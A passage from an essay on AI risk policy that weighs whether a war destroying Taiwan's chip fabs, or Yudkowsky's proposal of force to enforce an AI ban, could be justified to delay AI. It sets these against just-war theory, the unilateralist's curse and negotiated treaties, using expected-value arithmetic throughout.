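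Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high if the United States races ahead with a national project, medium if countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage, and low if countries agree to halt. A war that left two hostile governments rebuilding their AI programs would lead to something more like the national project than the halt. These ratings are their judgments, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a government that expects its enemy to attack again will find it hard to spend an extra year on testing.

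A war might instead frighten both countries into being more careful, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Suppose the danger from AI starts at 10%, then falls to 6.6% if careful research follows the war or rises to 15% if a military race follows. In a conventional war that kills 500,000 people, the average danger falls by enough to outweigh the deaths only if the chance of a race is below about 40%. If the expected death toll is 250 million, that chance has to be below 5%. Both limits leave out the harm from delayed medical advances.

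If the war raises the danger on average, Δ*P* is negative and so is every term in the formula, so counting more people makes the result worse. An increase of one percentage point means an expected loss of 83 million lives among people now alive, or a trillion lives if *L* is 100 trillion. Stakes this large could justify a delay that made AI safer, but in this case they would be the strongest reason to avoid the war.

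Counting deaths misses one benefit of delay. If a catastrophe happens four years later, its victims get up to four more years of life. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, this averages about 0.4 years for each person alive. But if people would otherwise live another 40 years, raising that chance by one percentage point cancels the gain. If AI would have given them 1,400 years, raising it by 0.03 points is enough to cancel the gain.

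### Yudkowsky's case for enforcing a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit MIRI, made the best-known argument for using force to stop AI in a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would agree to shut down the large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, those states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even at some risk of nuclear war.

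Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, proposes a ban that the United States and China would enforce together, so a war between them would make the plan impossible. He insists that any force used to enforce it should be lawful, predictable and easy to avoid. If North Korea built a secret data center with stolen chips, he says, other countries should first explain that they were terrified and ask it to stop. If diplomacy failed, they should use conventional weapons. He sees no reason to use nuclear weapons first.

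The same essay argues that partial measures achieve very little, because shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths. By that reasoning, destroying Taiwan's fabs would only postpone the catastrophe unless governments used the time to agree on a ban.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the full argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three main premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost certainly want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with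 no end date but still seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

The reviewer for The Argument agrees with about half of the book but thinks it depends on premises it barely defends. Lawfare calls the book's central claim unproven. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complains that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical AI disaster more than the nuclear war his plan could cause.

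How frightening the plan is depends mostly on how likely one thinks the disaster is. Suppose that a strike has a probability *x* of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a probability *y* of starting a nuclear war that kills 5 billion. Counting only people now alive, it saves lives if

8.3*x* > 5*y*.

If *x* is 99%, the strike is worth it even if nuclear war is certain. If *x* is 1%, it is worth it only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1.7%. One critic in the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article accepts that the plan makes sense for someone 99% sure of doom, but calls it insane for anyone who puts the danger below 20%. That is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports, since removing a 20% danger could justify a 33% chance of nuclear war. But destroying one data center would rarely remove the whole danger, and if the owner rebuilt it, *x* would be close to zero.

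Another reader objects more generally that people who know their estimate is far higher than most experts' should be cautious about taking extreme action based on it, even after allowing for the chance that they are wrong. The reader worries less about recommending action to governments, because governments will also hear from other experts.

A third criticism, from the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, is that a treaty authorizing such strikes would set a dangerous precedent. Countries never agreed to bomb anyone suspected of building a nuclear reactor, even when experts expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. Yudkowsky thinks vague threats are more dangerous than explicit ones, since wars have started when leaders misunderstood what another country would fight over. Clear rules would reduce that risk, but they would also make it humiliating for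 a government to back down after someone broke them.

### Judging a war and starting one

Some people who worry about AI would see a benefit in the loss of Taiwan's fabs, because it would slow the growth of compute when most proposed policies would not. They can hold that view and still consider the toll in lives, wealth and international order far too high, just as someone could conclude that an earthquake had made AI safer without being glad that it had killed people.

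Starting a war to delay AI is different from an accidental delay, partly because it could bring less safety for the same length of delay. An earthquake would give no government an enemy to beat, but a government attacked to hold back its AI would know that its rival considered AI worth killing for. It would then have a strong reason to rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor.

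Many philosophers also think that adding up lives cannot justify killing people, because people have a right not to be killed for others' benefit, even when the benefit is large. Bostrom's heart patient can consent to surgery, but the families living near a fab have not agreed to die for others' safety. AI developers may also be exposing everyone to a risk that few people have accepted. That could justify using the law against them, and perhaps limited force, but it would not justify killing bystanders.

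Just-war theory, a long tradition of thought about when fighting is permissible, requires a state to have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, and to have tried other means. The expected harm must be proportionate to the good, and soldiers must not target civilians. Most versions allow a state to strike first only when an attack is close. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a first strike only against an enemy that intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and only when waiting would greatly increase the danger.

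Most AI projects don't meet that test, because their developers don't intend harm and no one knows how near the danger is. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor. A government close to losing control of a superintelligence would be a harder case, because the danger could be immediate and worldwide even though nobody intended it. But destroying the chip industry would be an odd response to an immediate danger, since the project could continue on the chips it already had.

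Uncertainty makes starting a war even harder to justify. The deaths would begin at once, while the benefit would depend on a long chain of guesses about safety research, politics and technology. Leaders who want a war for other reasons could also choose whichever guesses support it. An AI catastrophe would be as irreversible as a war, so uncertainty can't justify ignoring the danger, but it is a reason for governments to prefer measures they can reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

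There is also a problem with letting each government decide for itself. Suppose an attack would do more harm than good, and each of five nuclear-armed governments has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The government most likely to act is the one with the most extreme estimate, and an extreme estimate is more likely to be wrong.

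### What negotiated limits could buy

Just-war theory's demand to try other means first matters here, because an agreement might delay AI as long as a war would. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, all of whom work at MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited AI training. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a bit less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

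Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would visit data centers, much as American and Russian inspectors checked each other's nuclear forces under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* makes the same comparison.

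How long limits could delay AI depends on who joins. The table compares Scher and colleagues' estimates with the delay from a war that destroys Taiwan's fabs.

| What delays AI | Time it might buy | Direct deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses alone | About 6 months | None |
| The United States and China pause, but other countries don't | Perhaps two years | None |
| All countries pause | Possibly decades | None, unless states enforce it by force |
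| A war destroys Taiwan's fabs | About 3 to 5 years | 500,000 if it stays conventional, or an expected 250 million with a 5% chance of nuclear war |

Each year of delay to AI's medical advances would lead to the same number of deaths whether a treaty or a war caused it, so the two options differ in war deaths and in how well people use the time. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and each year of delay cuts that risk by a tenth, a two-year delay by treaty would lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points, and a four-year delay by war would lower it by 3.4. The extra two years would save an expected 128 million people. A 2.5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion would roughly cancel that gain, even if safety research went as well during the war as it would under the treaty.

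An agreement might never happen. Scher and colleagues say governments lack the political will for one. They also admit that an agreement would mean giving up useful AI, exposing secrets to inspectors, ending the American lead, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They propose starting with small steps, such as sharing information, and adding limits as trust grows.

Countries could also cheat. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI chips, particularly in small groups, are easier to hide than a uranium plant. Scher and colleagues would answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions before moving to stronger measures, so their plan also carries a risk of war. But failed negotiations would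 not by themselves kill anyone, and the countries could try again.

A planned slowdown could also use the time much better than a war would. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then carries out its original development plan, finishing no more than a year late. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The numbers depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The method works because compute keeps growing during the pause, which leaves more of it for safety. A war that destroyed the fabs would take that compute away.

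Governments can also change the length of an agreed pause as they learn more. Bostrom finds that when researchers can test a system, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing the tests and to wait longer if it fails. A war would cause roughly the same delay whatever the tests showed.
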